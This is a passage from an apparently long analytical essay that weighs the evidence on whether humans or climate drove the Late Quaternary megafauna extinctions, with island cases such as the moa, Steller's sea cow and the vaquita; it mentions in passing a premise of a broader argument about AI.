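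The team next reran those 900 versions without hunting. The simulated mammoths were more numerous throughout and lasted much longer, and in a few cold refuges they might never have died out. Hunting brought the climate-driven declines forward by up to 4,000 years in some regions. But until 11,000 years ago, climatic change alone explained more than half of the variation in a measure of how close the mammoths came to extinction. Human population growth became equally important only after that.

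In other models, too, people and climate acted together. *Millennial processes of population decline, range contraction and near extinction* used 55,000 simulations to study the European bison, which narrowly survived, and concluded that warming and human pressure interacted to shrink its range. In *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026) simulated about 2,000 mammal species worldwide, including people, with predation and competition between them. They found that the harsh climate of the last glacial maximum, when the ice sheets were largest, created the conditions for decline, but that the spread of people was crucial to the loss of mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths.

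### How much depends on the assumptions

Critics object that a simulation of overkill can produce whatever its builder assumes. Nobody knows how many mammoths a band killed in a year, and in the simple equation a change from 3% to 5% determines whether the species survives. *Explaining the Pleistocene megafaunal extinctions* (Brook and Bowman, 2002) showed that the results of the early models depended heavily on how naive the modellers assumed the prey to be. Barry Brook went on to work on both the *Diprotodon* and the mammoth simulations, so he was not opposed to modelling itself.

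Modellers usually answer doubts about their assumptions by varying them and checking whether the animals still die out. Brook and Johnson's result held when the surviving animals bred better and when hunting became less efficient as prey grew scarce. In *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, Surovell (2026) tried 10,000 random combinations of human numbers, hunting rates and breeding rates, and the prey died out in 99.1% of them.

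That last figure is weaker support than it seems. Surovell was studying how accurately researchers can date an extinction, so he deliberately assumed that hunting had caused one. In his main example, 100 people arrive among 100,000 prey animals and grow in number by up to 1% a year until there are 10,000 of them. Each person kills 0.75 animals a year however rare the prey becomes, and people switch to other food without their population shrinking. The prey can add at most 3,500 animals a year, so once there are about 4,700 people, they kill more each year than the prey can replace. Trying many values for the numbers shows that the result does not depend on any single value, but it does not test the assumption that hunters never go hungry or lose interest in rare prey.

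The form of the hunting term also affects whether people would have noticed the decline. In Surovell's example, the human population passes 4,700 about 450 years after arrival, and the prey is gone by year 514. Most of the collapse therefore fits within a single long life, so old people would have remembered plentiful herds. When hunters kill a fixed share of the animals instead, as in the table above, the decline slows as the herd shrinks. The claim that prehistoric hunters could not have seen what they were doing is more plausible for slow extinctions.

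Fordham and colleagues can better answer the charge that they assumed their conclusion, because they tested their simulations against evidence they had not used to build them. But that evidence did little to narrow down the hunting rate. The 900 simulations that matched it best had almost as wide a range of hunting rates as the original 90,000, so light and heavy hunting fitted the mammoth record about equally well. The team suggests that hunting varied too much from place to place for a single rate to matter, and that people may also have harmed mammoths in other ways, such as by settling in the corridors the herds moved through. The simulations without hunting show how much difference hunting made in those models, but not how much hunting there really was.

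Prey naivety is still the harder assumption to defend, particularly for slow extinctions. An extinction that took 760 years would have given mammoths about thirty generations to become wary of people. Animals that died out within a century or two of meeting their first hunters would have had far less time to learn.

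## Did people cause the continental extinctions?

A simulation can show that modest hunting was enough to end a species, but not that people did the hunting. Evidence for that has to come from bones, dates, ancient climates and DNA. Until the 1960s, according to *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research*, researchers generally blamed the warming at the end of the last ice age. They had little evidence that people and North America's large animals had lived in the same places at the same time. Radiocarbon dating then showed that people had arrived before the animals were gone, and Martin based the overkill hypothesis on that overlap.

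Most researchers now blame people, a changing climate, or both. These explanations predict different things about which animals died, when they died, and what traces people left.

### Which animals died

Svenning and colleagues count 57 species of land mammal weighing 1,000 kg or more in the late Quaternary, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. The survivors were three elephants, four rhinos, two wild relatives of cattle, the hippopotamus and the giraffe. Very few mammal species weighing 1 to 9 kg died out.

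Hunting for meat would produce this pattern of losses among large animals, because they offer the most food and breed slowly. Other things people brought with them, such as dogs, diseases and fire, would not have killed off mainly large species so consistently. Svenning and colleagues add that no other extinction in the last 66 million years was so concentrated among large animals, even when the climate changed drastically.

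But a changing climate can also be harder on large animals, because they breed slowly and anything that raises their death rate puts them at risk. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) describes how this could have happened in North America during the Younger Dryas, a cold spell from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago. Sharper seasons would have left plants less time to grow, and rising carbon dioxide may have made them less nutritious. Moose and deer could cope with such food better than mammoths or ground sloths. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026) points out that small mammals also have an advantage in a warming climate, because they lose heat more easily.

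Body size alone therefore doesn't show whether hunting or climate caused the extinctions. But the climate explanation doesn't account for why large animals suffered so much more this time than in earlier climate upheavals.

Some smaller species did disappear. Stewart and colleagues mention birds, reptiles and a species of spruce in North America. Hunting does not directly explain the loss of a spruce, and some scholars take these losses as a sign that the climate was reshaping whole communities of plants and animals. Svenning and colleagues answer that plant losses were rare and that many of the smaller victims had depended on large animals. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* supports the second point, reporting that birds were more likely to die out where the megafauna losses were severe and if carrion made up more of their diet.

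Several surviving species, including the American bison, also became smaller, and both sides cite this as evidence. Stewart and colleagues list it among the signs of a changing climate, while Svenning and colleagues treat it as a milder form of the losses they blame on people. Because the change is consistent with both explanations, it should not count as evidence for either.

### Whether the losses followed people

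If people caused the extinctions, the losses in each place should begin after people arrived. They broadly do, which is one of the oldest arguments for overkill, but the details fit this pattern much less neatly.

In Australia, many researchers place the extinctions between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when people were spreading across the continent. Critics reply that some species last appear in the fossil record well before then, while others lived alongside people for tens of thousands of years. According to *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of the literature, about a third of Australia's extinct species have no dates at all, so it is hard to argue that those species vanished either soon after people arrived or long before.

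Where dated bones are scarce, researchers can instead count the spores of fungi that grow on dung. When large plant-eaters become rare, so do the spores in lake mud. Svenning and colleagues have collected several of these spore records.

| Place | When the spores declined (years ago) | Climate at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | about 41,000 | no substantial change |
| Peruvian Andes, at 3,000 m | 16,800–15,800 | changing |
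| South-eastern Brazil | 15,000–11,000 | becoming wetter |
| Eastern North America | about 14,000–13,000 | fairly mild, before the Younger Dryas |
| Peruvian Andes, at 4,000 m | 13,000–12,300 | no obvious event |

Svenning and colleagues conclude that the final declines came close to or after the arrival of people. The Australian and North American records fit that conclusion well, but the lower Andean site fits it badly. By a common estimate, people first reached South America 15,500 years ago, more than a thousand years after the decline at that site began.

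That estimate causes another difficulty. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* concludes that early hunters were an important driver of the losses, but also that large animals kept increasing for about 2,500 years after people arrived. They declined from about 12,900 years ago, once people were using Fishtail points, stone spear tips that many archaeologists associate with big-game hunting. The paper suggests that the first arrivals were few and ate many kinds of food, and that specialised hunters came later. This is plausible, but the decline also began at the same time as the Younger Dryas.

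People may have reached South America much earlier still. *Anthropic cut marks in extinct megafauna bones from the Pampean region* reports butchery marks made by people on bones in Argentina from the last glacial maximum, which ended around 20,000 years ago. If that is right, people and large animals shared the continent for many thousands of years before the main losses. That would rule out quick overkill there, but not slow overkill.

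Dated remains can also suggest the wrong order of events. Researchers will almost certainly never find remains of the last mammoth or the first camp. Surovell used his simulated extinction, in which hunters and prey coexisted for just over 500 years, to estimate how large the resulting errors should be. He drew 30 random dates from the prey's remains and 30 from the camps, allowing for the decay of older material, and compared the youngest bone with the oldest camp. The youngest bone was typically only 58 years too old, but the oldest camp was 486 years too young, because the first people were few and left little behind. In more than half of the trials, the animals seemed to have died out before people arrived.

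So a gap of a few centuries between the last dated animal and the first dated camp is not evidence against overkill. Surovell's result does not explain longer gaps, because he concludes that archaeologists should be able to find sites from within five centuries of people's arrival, even if the population grew slowly. If a species seems to have disappeared thousands of years before people arrived, either the dates are wrong or people did not kill it.

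Eurasia has the opposite problem. Mammoths in Siberia lived alongside modern humans for more than 35,000 years. People were hunting them in the north 45,000 years ago, and mammoths survived on the mainland until well after the ice age ended 11,700 years ago. Svenning and colleagues argue that we should expect long overlaps if human numbers and hunting skills grew gradually, and they reject the idea that people swept through a continent and emptied it at once. But if overkill can take either five centuries or 35,000 years, the timing of an extinction can hardly be evidence against it.

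### Why earlier ice ages spared the large animals

Ice ages have come and gone roughly every 100,000 years for about the last million years, and the large animals lived through the earlier ones. Elephants and their relatives had been in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million when they disappeared from both. Some earlier ice ages were colder than the last one and had larger ice sheets, and abrupt temperature swings were common in them too. Climate change during those earlier periods wiped out trees in Europe and molluscs in the Atlantic and Mediterranean, but not the large animals.

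Svenning and colleagues consider this a strong argument against climate as the cause, and it is hard to answer. They also point out that the mammoth and the woolly rhino were not typical victims. They count 134 extinct species of land mammal weighing 100 kg or more, and only a handful lived in the cold north. Most lived in temperate or tropical regions, and many could live in several habitats and eat many kinds of plants. Some places that lost most of their large animals, such as California and the pampas of South America, had a fairly stable climate.

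Stewart and colleagues reply that the Younger Dryas was an unusual cold spell. Around the Great Lakes, temperatures fell by about 5°C, and pine forest replaced open spruce parkland within about a century. This deprived mammoths of open country and mastodons of spruce. But the argument works poorly in the American Southwest, where mammoths and sloths seem to have increased during a severe drought and declined when the Younger Dryas began. Researchers disagree about how the vegetation changed, and Stewart and colleagues admit that changes in plants do not easily explain the southwestern losses.

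Growth layers in mastodon tusks indicate that the animals matured at younger and younger ages over the last thousand years before they died out. Hungry animals usually mature late, so researchers who studied the tusks concluded that a lack of food did not cause the extinction. Hunting could explain the earlier maturity, because it leaves more food for each surviving animal.

The Younger Dryas also cannot explain losses in Australia some 30,000 years earlier. Anyone who blames climate for all the extinctions worldwide needs a separate climatic cause for each region, and has to explain why each was so much worse for large animals than anything in the previous million years.

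Global comparisons suggest that people caused the extinctions. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), Sandom, Faurby and colleagues compared countries' losses of mammals weighing 10 kg or more from 132,000 to 1,000 years ago. Losses were heaviest where neither modern humans nor their extinct relatives had lived before. Climate was at most weakly linked to the losses, and only in Eurasia. In a 2023 analysis that Svenning and colleagues cite, Lemoine and others found that climate's contribution was negligible.

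Such studies compare many countries but have few independent cases. People entered Australia once and the Americas perhaps a few times, so dozens of American countries mostly repeat one event. Africa also differs from South America in ways other than its long history of human hunting. Archaeologists and geologists have also criticized the data. The 2025 review reports that poor dating undermines many of these comparisons and that some contain plain errors about the fossils.

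### Counting bones and camps in North America

Stewart and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in North America. They used 521 radiocarbon dates from large animals and 938 from archaeological sites, reasoning that larger populations of animals and people should leave more datable bones and camps. They took temperature data from a Greenland ice core. If hunting caused the losses, animals should become rarer as people become more numerous.

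A radiocarbon date is a range, often several centuries wide, so nobody can say exactly how many dated animals died in a given century. Stewart and colleagues generated many sequences that fitted the ranges, ran the comparison on each, and combined the results. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, animal numbers had no consistent relationship with human numbers, but they fell when temperatures fell. Both results held for individual kinds of animal, for separate regions, and over the longer period from 20,000 to 10,000 years ago.

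If the result is right, it contradicts the idea that a growing population of hunters steadily killed off the animals. But it does not rule people out, because even a few hunters could have done great damage, for instance by killing off mammoths that kept the landscape open for other species, or by breaking up herds into groups too small to last.

Pelton, Mackie and two colleagues, including Surovell, think the records are too poor for any such test (*Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, 2022). They found that 114 of the 442 human dates in the main period did not come from archaeological remains, and that these were most common in the earliest centuries. They think only the Clovis people, who made distinctive stone spear points, certainly hunted the extinct animals, and did so for only about 700 of the 3,300 years that Stewart and colleagues analysed.

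The animal dates have problems too. Four western sites supply a third of the animal dates from the longer period, and the tar pits of Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles alone supply 13.5%. The number of dated bones from a tar pit depends partly on when the tar was trapping animals. Bones also decay, so older ones are rarer. Since the world was colder earlier in the period, decay alone could make animals seem scarcer in colder times. Stewart and colleagues had tried correcting for decay and found that doing so made no clear difference, but Pelton and colleagues do not trust the correction. In their reply, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) restated their finding.

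Pelton and colleagues still trust the part of the record where dated bones become rarer toward the present. Nothing is known to destroy young bones faster than old ones, so the animals probably became rarer too. That decline begins about 13,000 years ago, when signs of people become widespread. The Younger Dryas cold period began about a century later, and radiocarbon dates are rarely precise enough to separate the two. Better methods may not help much where both possible causes arrived at almost the same time.

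### What the DNA of the survivors shows

Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, avoided the gaps in the fossil record by studying the genomes of 139 large living species, usually from one animal per species.

Researchers can infer a population's history from a single genome because every animal inherits two copies, one from each parent. At any point along the genome, the two copies descend from one ancestor, and the number of mutations separating them indicates roughly how long ago that ancestor lived. In a small population, two copies are likely to share a recent ancestor. If many stretches of the genome trace back to the same period, the breeding population was probably small then.

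Populations had clearly declined in 91% of the species, and larger species had declined more. On average, numbers fell by about 3% between a million and 50,000 years ago, and then by about 89% in the last 50,000 years. The steep decline began between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, depending on the region.

Bergman and colleagues then asked whether they could have predicted this from climate. For each species, they worked out how its numbers had responded to temperature and rainfall between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, and used that relationship to predict its numbers over the last 100,000 years. The predictions fit well at first, but were far too high for the last 25,000 years. Of 32 models of the full period, the best included no climate effects, only a decline in numbers that began once people arrived.

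That model is based on people's arrival, which happens once in each region, late in the record, so it will fit almost any decline that starts late and continues, whatever caused it. Bergman and colleagues mention other limits. When a population splits into isolated groups, its DNA can look as if its size had changed, though they doubt that so many different animals would have split up at the same time. They used only yearly averages of temperature and rainfall. Their main comparisons cover windows of 25,000 years, which are much too long to reveal the effects of the Younger Dryas. In the Americas, the decline also began before any widely accepted date for people's arrival.

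According to *Mitogenomes revealed the history of bison colonization of Northern Plains*, bison numbers in North America were stable until about 25,000 years ago and fell almost tenfold between 20,000 and about 11,000 years ago. This decline began before most estimates of when people arrived, which suggests that climate contributed to it. Bison had fully recovered by 5,500 years ago, even though people were present throughout the recovery, perhaps because the mammoths and horses that had shared their pastures were gone.

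### Why there are so few kill sites

Archaeologists have found stone points among mammoth bones and cut marks on the remains of giant sloths, but they have found few such sites for the number of species that died out. The archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer, who published *A requiem for North American overkill* in 2003, are leading critics of the overkill hypothesis. They argue that if people had hunted dozens of kinds of animal to extinction, there should be far more evidence of it.

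The strength of this objection depends on how many kill sites should have survived. In the herd of 10,000 from the previous section, people killing 5% a year would kill about 20,000 animals before the last one died. Archaeologists would know of two of those kills if they found one in every 10,000, or 20 if they found one in every 1,000. Nobody knows the true rate. Most carcasses rot or erode away, and hunters may carry off the meat and leave the heavy bones where nobody will think to dig.

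Defenders of overkill have tried to estimate the rate from the decay of other remains and from kill sites of species that survived. According to the 2025 review, they concluded that the number of kill sites for extinct species is about what we should expect, given how few people there were and how briefly they overlapped with the animals. The brief overlap helps explain the number only if the extinctions were quick. Defenders who think overkill took many thousands of years have to explain why the additional hunting left so little evidence.

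The known sites at least show that people ate these animals. Svenning and colleagues cite kill sites of many extinct species in Africa, Eurasia and the Americas, and those in South America span about 10,000 years. At an Argentine site described in *The Arrival of Homo sapiens into the Southern Cone*, people butchered an extinct horse and a giant ground sloth about 14,000 years ago. They brought parts of the carcasses to a low hill near a lake and broke the larger bones with heavy stones. But cut marks rarely show whether people killed an animal or found it dead, and the researchers leave both possibilities open.

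Chemical studies of human bones can show what people ate over many years, including meat from animals whose bones never reached the camp. Heavy nitrogen builds up along the food chain, and mammoths had unusually high levels of it for plant-eaters. At a site in Crimea, most of the bones hunters left came from saiga, a small antelope. Yet according to *Isotopic analyses suggest mammoth and plant in the diet*, saiga supplied less than 20% of the protein people got from meat, while mammoth may have supplied the largest share, 40–50%.

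*Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals* extends this finding to much of Europe. Between 50,000 and 30,000 years ago, people from south-western France to Crimea seem to have got most of their protein from mammoth. Bones at two Belgian sites suggest that they preferred young mammoths and possibly killed the mothers too. Hunting this way is damaging to a species that breeds slowly.

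This weakens the argument from rare kill sites, but it does not show that hunting ended the species. Mammoths survived in Eurasia for more than 20,000 years after the period when people were eating so many of them. The guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, was probably the most heavily hunted large animal in early South America, and it still lives there. To tell whether people ate too many of an animal, researchers would need to know how many there were and how fast they bred, and neither bones nor chemistry can provide both.

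### The cut bone from Mammoth Cave

Australia has no accepted kill sites. For decades, the best candidate was the shin bone of an extinct short-faced kangaroo from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia, with a deep cut that Michael Archer and two colleagues described in 1980 as a possible sign of butchery. Archer has now withdrawn that interpretation. In *Australia's First Peoples*, Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025) report that they scanned the bone and found at least nine long cracks that had formed as it dried. A short crack beneath the cut runs between two of these and stops at each, so it must be younger than they are. It probably formed when someone made the cut, so that person was working on a dry bone or a fossil, perhaps to prise it out of the cave wall.

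The team suggests that Australia's first peoples collected fossils. A man from the Kimberley region, in the far north-west, had given a team member a charm containing a tooth of *Zygomaturus*, an extinct marsupial otherwise unknown in northern Australia. The tooth's chemistry closely matched that of teeth from Mammoth Cave, at the other end of Western Australia, although the test could not prove it came from there.

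Archer and colleagues also reviewed three other claims. An earlier study had attributed the marks on a *Diprotodon* tooth to a small marsupial predator. Researchers still dispute whether certain eggshells came from a giant flightless bird or a much smaller species. A *Diprotodon* bone from a rock shelter has no cut marks, and people may have carried it there as a fossil. They conclude that there is no hard evidence that people in Australia killed or butchered any animal of an extinct megafaunal species, but add that this does not mean it never happened.

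The finding removes evidence for overkill but is only weak evidence against it. Archaeologists know of few Australian sites old enough to contain such a kill, and many bones from that time have decayed. If people killed only a few young animals, as Brook and Johnson proposed, they would have left even less evidence. Still, the case for overkill in Australia now rests almost entirely on timing, comparison with other continents and models. It is weaker than the case in the Americas, where people certainly ate some of the animals that died out.

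### Climate and people together

Many researchers think climate and people may both have contributed. A cold or dry period could have broken a species up into small, scattered herds, and hunters could then have killed off herds too small to recover. Climate and people also acted together in several of the models in the previous section, including the global one that Venugopal and colleagues presented at a conference in May 2026.

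Raia and colleagues reach a similar view in their August 2026 review. They call climate alone "clearly insufficient" as an explanation, especially where the animals had never met people, but think that climate and hunting together probably explain the loss of some species. Raia and two of his three co-authors also worked on the global model, so the two publications are not independent.

Saying that both climate and people caused the extinctions can mean different things. If mammoths would have survived the warming without hunters, as they had survived earlier warm periods, then people caused their extinction even if the climate had already killed nine in ten. If the last herds would have died out anyway, people only hastened the extinction. Field evidence seldom distinguishes these cases because it doesn't show what would have happened without people. The closest comparison is the record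 of earlier ice ages, which favours the first case for most species.

That record, together with the repeated losses after people reached new continents, makes climate alone the least convincing explanation of the worldwide event. It is much harder to say how much people contributed to the losses on any one continent or of any one species. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* suggests that the pressures differed between ecosystems and that no single factor explains all the losses. Premise 1 of the argument about AI is that people caused the extinctions "or most of them". If "caused" means that the animals would otherwise have survived, the evidence makes the premise likely but is far from proving it.

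### How scholars divide

For the 2025 review, a team read 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024 and recorded the main cause proposed in each. It was people in 82 papers (23%), climate in another 82 (23%), and both in 71 (20%). About a third of the papers gave no main cause.

Answers differ sharply by field. In ecology journals, 36% of papers blamed people and 17% blamed climate. In journals of Quaternary science, which covers the geology and climate of the period, 15% blamed people and 31% blamed climate. Most archaeology papers (58%) named no main cause. In a 2018 survey of researchers, ecologists likewise mostly blamed people, while archaeologists mostly considered the question open.

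The favoured explanation also varies by region. Studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly favour climate, whereas global studies overwhelmingly favour people. For Australia and the Americas, people, climate and a combination of the two have similar support. Among papers that named one of these three explanations, the share blaming climate fell from 44% in 2010–2014 to 28% in recent years, while the share blaming both rose from 19% to 35%. The share blaming people stayed at about 38%.

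The review concludes that scholars remain deeply divided over Australia and the Americas, and it criticises Svenning and colleagues for suggesting otherwise. This is a fair description of opinion, but it does not show that the evidence is evenly balanced. The review's tally gives a study of one Arctic species the same weight as a comparison of every continent, and a paper from 1970 the same weight as one that uses ancient DNA. Some authors tested the cause they named, while others took it from earlier work. Archaeologists who name no cause may be more cautious, or may have been writing about something else.

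Researchers also tend to study places where the cause they know best is easiest to see. A climate scientist working in the Arctic will find animals responding to the cold, while an ecologist comparing continents will notice that extinctions follow the arrival of people, and both can be right about what they studied.

The papers are also not independent of one another. The review found that a fairly small number of groups who publish together shape much of the debate. Jens-Christian Svenning, for example, co-wrote the 2014 global comparison, the study of 139 genomes and the 2024 review that cites both as evidence that people caused the extinctions. A reader could count all three as separate support for that view, although they share much of the same thinking.

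The same data can also lead to different conclusions. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, used an older statistical method to analyse the same North American dates that Stewart and colleagues later used. They linked three cases of extinction to hunting and five to climate, whereas Stewart and colleagues found no effect of human numbers anywhere. A tally would record one paper for mixed causes and one for climate, even though both analysed the same dates.

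## Islands and recent centuries: extinctions with a known cause

Hardly anyone disputes that people wiped out the moa of New Zealand. Nine species of these wingless birds, weighing from about 12 kg to about 250 kg, lived there when Polynesian settlers arrived, and all were extinct about two centuries later. No ice age was ending at the time, and the events are recent enough for archaeologists to date them to within decades. People also caused the loss of a giant sea mammal, a river dolphin and many island birds. These cases can show whether people can end a species just by making a living, regardless of what killed the mammoth.

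### The moa of New Zealand

A team led by George Perry of the University of Auckland checked 653 radiocarbon dates from moa remains and used the most precise. It dated people's arrival from the droppings of Pacific rats, which came with the settlers, and from seeds the rats had gnawed. Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014) puts settlement in the mid-13th century and the death of the last moa between 1420 and 1470, most likely in the early 1440s. Large and small species disappeared at about the same time. After 150 years of settlement, only a few small populations remained, in remote mountains, and they lasted about another 50 years.

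Richard Holdaway of the University of Canterbury and his colleagues think the moa died out even faster. The earliest signs of people lie just above ash from a volcanic eruption in about 1314. According to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa*, the team therefore dates settlement to the early 14th century and concludes that the moa were gone within 120 years. The two accounts may be compatible. *Vital evidence*, a study of radiocarbon dating in New Zealand, cites research suggesting that people first arrived in the mid to late 13th century but that widespread settlement began later. On either account, the whole extinction would fit within the margin of error of many ice-age dates.

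Both teams conclude that very few people were enough to wipe out the moa. Holdaway and his colleagues estimate that about 400 people settled the islands and that there were still fewer than 2,000 in 1400. At the height of moa hunting there was about one person for every 100 square kilometres. Perry's team assumed about 58,000 moa and 100 settlers, whose number grew by 1% a year. They calculated that the moa would die out within 200 years if each person killed only about five a year. On those figures, the settlers killed 500 birds in their first year, less than 1% of the total, and a century later about 270 people were killing 1,350 a year. Moa lived long and had few young, so they could not make up even these losses.

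Some researchers had argued, from a small amount of DNA, that volcanic eruptions or disease had cut moa numbers before people reached New Zealand. A population that shrinks for a long time loses genetic variety, because some gene variants disappear by chance. Allentoft, Heller and colleagues, in *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization*, looked for such a loss in 281 moa of four species. The birds came from five fossil sites within ten kilometres of one another, and most had lived in the 4,000 years before the extinction.

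None of the four species had lost genetic diversity, and the ten oldest specimens of each were genetically much like the ten youngest. For one of the two largest species, the data were about five times as probable if the population was growing as if it was shrinking. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that about 25,000 birds of that species were alive when people landed, though with a wide margin of error. For the other three species, the data were too weak to reconstruct past population sizes.

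Moa died out too quickly for the extinction to leave a mark on their DNA. A sudden population crash from another cause would have left no mark either, but it would have had to hit nine species at once, just before people landed. *The effect of climate and environmental change on the megafaunal moa* also concludes, from the DNA of two species, that moa would have been much less likely to die out without people.

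People harmed moa mainly by eating them. Early rubbish heaps hold large quantities of butchered moa bone and eggshell, evidence of a kind that is scarce on the continents. Settlers also burned forest and brought rats and dogs, which may have harmed the birds as a side effect. In *Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia*, Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues reconstructed how the ranges of six moa species shrank. The last moa lived in cold, high places that suited them poorly but that people seldom reached, which suggests they were safest where hunters were few. Haast's eagle, a huge predator of moa, also died out, probably because people had taken its food.

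There is no evidence that the settlers wanted the moa gone. In later Māori sayings, the bird is an image of something lost for good, so people eventually understood what had happened.

### Steller's sea cow

Steller's sea cow was a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes and grazed on kelp. It once lived along much of the North Pacific coast, but by the 18th century the main surviving population was around the Commander Islands, off Kamchatka. The naturalist Georg Steller described it after his ship was wrecked there in 1741. Fur hunters followed in search of sea otters and killed sea cows for food. The species was extinct by 1768, 27 years after Steller first saw it.

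In 2006, Samuel Turvey and Claire Risley used records of the Russian expeditions to estimate that the hunters had killed sea cows at more than seven times the rate the population could sustain. Much of the meat was wasted. Turvey and Risley concluded that hunting alone explains the extinction.

In 2016, James Estes and two colleagues proposed an additional cause of the sea cow's extinction. Sea otters eat sea urchins, and sea urchins eat kelp. By killing the otters, fur hunters let the urchins multiply and strip the kelp that sea cows ate. Estes and his colleagues argued that losing the kelp would probably have driven the sea cow extinct even if nobody had ever killed one. Turvey and Risley thought the loss of otters was unlikely to have contributed.

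The fur trade would be responsible either way; the dispute is over whether it harmed the sea cows by consuming them or as a by-product of its other activities. Otter skins also paid for the voyages, much as ivory pays for rhino poachers' trips, so ships kept coming however few sea cows remained. But the hunters wiped out a remnant population, and it is much less certain what had reduced the species to a few islands.

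### Dolphins and porpoises that nobody meant to catch

The Yangtze river dolphin, or baiji, lived only in one river system in China. In late 2006 Turvey and an international team spent six weeks searching its entire historical range in the main river and found none. They concluded that it was probably extinct and that the main cause was fishing gear set for other species, especially nets and long lines of bare hooks. People have reported sightings since then, but nobody has found a surviving population. In 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) listed the baiji as critically endangered and possibly extinct.

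The vaquita, a small porpoise found only in the upper Gulf of California, is also nearly extinct because it drowns in gillnets. Mexico News Daily's *May vaquita porpoise survey finds fewer specimens than in 2023* traces the decline to a boom in illegal fishing for totoaba, a fish that buyers in China prize as medicine. There were 567 vaquitas in 1997, according to Scientific American's *A Flicker of Hope for the World’s Rarest Porpoise*, and models indicate that the population may have fallen by 80% between 2011 and 2015.

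Survey teams saw 6 to 8 vaquitas in 2024. Sea Shepherd (2025), a conservation group that works with the Mexican government, reported 7 to 10 in 2025, including new calves. The higher count does not necessarily mean the population is recovering, because vaquitas swim in and out of the study area, and the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group (2024) treats such counts as minimums. Sea Shepherd's *Report of the Campaign for Visual Observer Training and Photographing of Vaquita* (2026) describes three sightings during ten windy days in May 2026. All three were outside the area of strictest protection, and two were in waters without the hooked concrete blocks that snag gillnets elsewhere. The next survey is due in spring 2027.

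In both cases, the harm is a by-product. Ignorance explains little of the vaquita's decline, because scientists have warned about it for decades and Mexico has banned gillnets from its habitat. The IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *Vaquita in the spotlight* (2026) reports that an international recovery committee still considers effective enforcement and the removal of gillnets essential. Anyone who knows this and still sets a gillnet there is reckless in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense.

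The ban has also given fishers a reason to resent the vaquita, because it restricts their fishing and the animal's extinction would remove the main argument for it. Harming a species as a by-product can therefore create a motive to eliminate it, although there is no sign that fishers deliberately hunt vaquitas.

### Rats, snails and cleared forest

On more than 40 Pacific islands, an average of almost half the bird species died out after people settled, most of them before Europeans arrived (Louys, Braje and colleagues, *No evidence for widespread island extinctions after Pleistocene hominin arrival*). Large and flightless birds suffered most. Settlers hunted, cleared forest and brought rats at the same time, so researchers can seldom say which of these caused a particular extinction. Hunting counts as consumption, and rats and forest clearing count as by-product damage.

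The cause of the extinctions on Big South Cape Island, off southern New Zealand, is unusually clear because only the rats were new. Ship rats got ashore in the early 1960s, probably from fishing boats, and overran the island within a few years. The island was the last refuge of a snipe, a wren and a bat, and biologists now believe all three are extinct. Wildlife officers saved a fourth species, the South Island saddleback, by moving 36 birds to islands without rats. Some biologists had doubted that rats could do so much harm and had argued against intervening.

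People have also released a destructive animal on purpose, to remove one pest, and unintentionally destroyed other species. In 1974 they brought a predatory snail to Tahiti to control the invasive giant African snail. According to *Extinction accounts*, a study of French Polynesia's native tree snails, each predator can eat about 50 snails the size of the native ones a year, far more than most of the native species could replace. Nobody monitored the predator after its release on Tahiti, or after a second release on the island of Moorea in 1977. The first survey came in 1980, and by 1982 the predator had spread widely across Moorea and few native tree snails survived where it lived.

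### Madagascar

Madagascar lost its elephant birds, giant lemurs, hippos and giant tortoises, and researchers disagree about why. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (Godfrey, Klukkert and colleagues, 2025) compares four explanations: overkill by the first hunters, drought alone, drought and hunting in a particular sequence, and a change in how people lived.

They reject the idea that the first hunters wiped out the large animals. Stone tools suggest that people were on the island more than 4,000 years ago, and chop marks on hippo bones suggest that they ate large animals for thousands of years. Yet the large animals' populations collapsed only about 1,000 years ago, after farmers and herders began to spread across the island with cattle, goats and dogs.

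Drought cannot explain the collapse in the wetter regions. Stalagmites, which record both rainfall and vegetation in their chemistry, show that grass replaced woody plants around one cave within about a century while rainfall hardly changed. People probably caused this change by clearing and burning the land. In the driest region, a severe drought reduced the animals' numbers first, but the same species had survived earlier droughts that were as bad or worse. Godfrey and colleagues think that farmers and herders then wiped out the remaining animals, partly by crowding the few remaining water sources.

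If so, people were destroying the animals' habitat as a by-product, competing with them for water and still eating them, all at the same time. Hunting may even have increased after people took up herding. Herders had other food and lost little when wild meat ran out, so they had less reason than foragers to avoid exhausting the game.

This account depends on people having arrived early. Some archaeologists think the old cut marks on the bones are natural or come from careless digging, and that people first arrived little more than 1,000 years ago. In that case the collapse followed soon after settlement, much as it did in New Zealand. Godfrey and colleagues answer that a careful recent excavation found similar chop marks, and that new dates put some of the disputed bones at about 3,500 and 1,600 years old. People are the likely cause on either view, but if Godfrey and colleagues are right,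 people lived beside these animals for millennia before becoming dangerous to them.

### Early islanders who did little damage

Louys and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale when they reviewed the islands that people or their extinct relatives reached during the Pleistocene, which ended 11,700 years ago. They checked whether native species disappeared within 5,000 years of that arrival. If people had always been as destructive as they were in New Zealand, the losses should be clearest on islands that had never been joined to a continent. But Cyprus and Kume, a small Japanese island, were the only islands where all the recorded extinctions came soon after people arrived.

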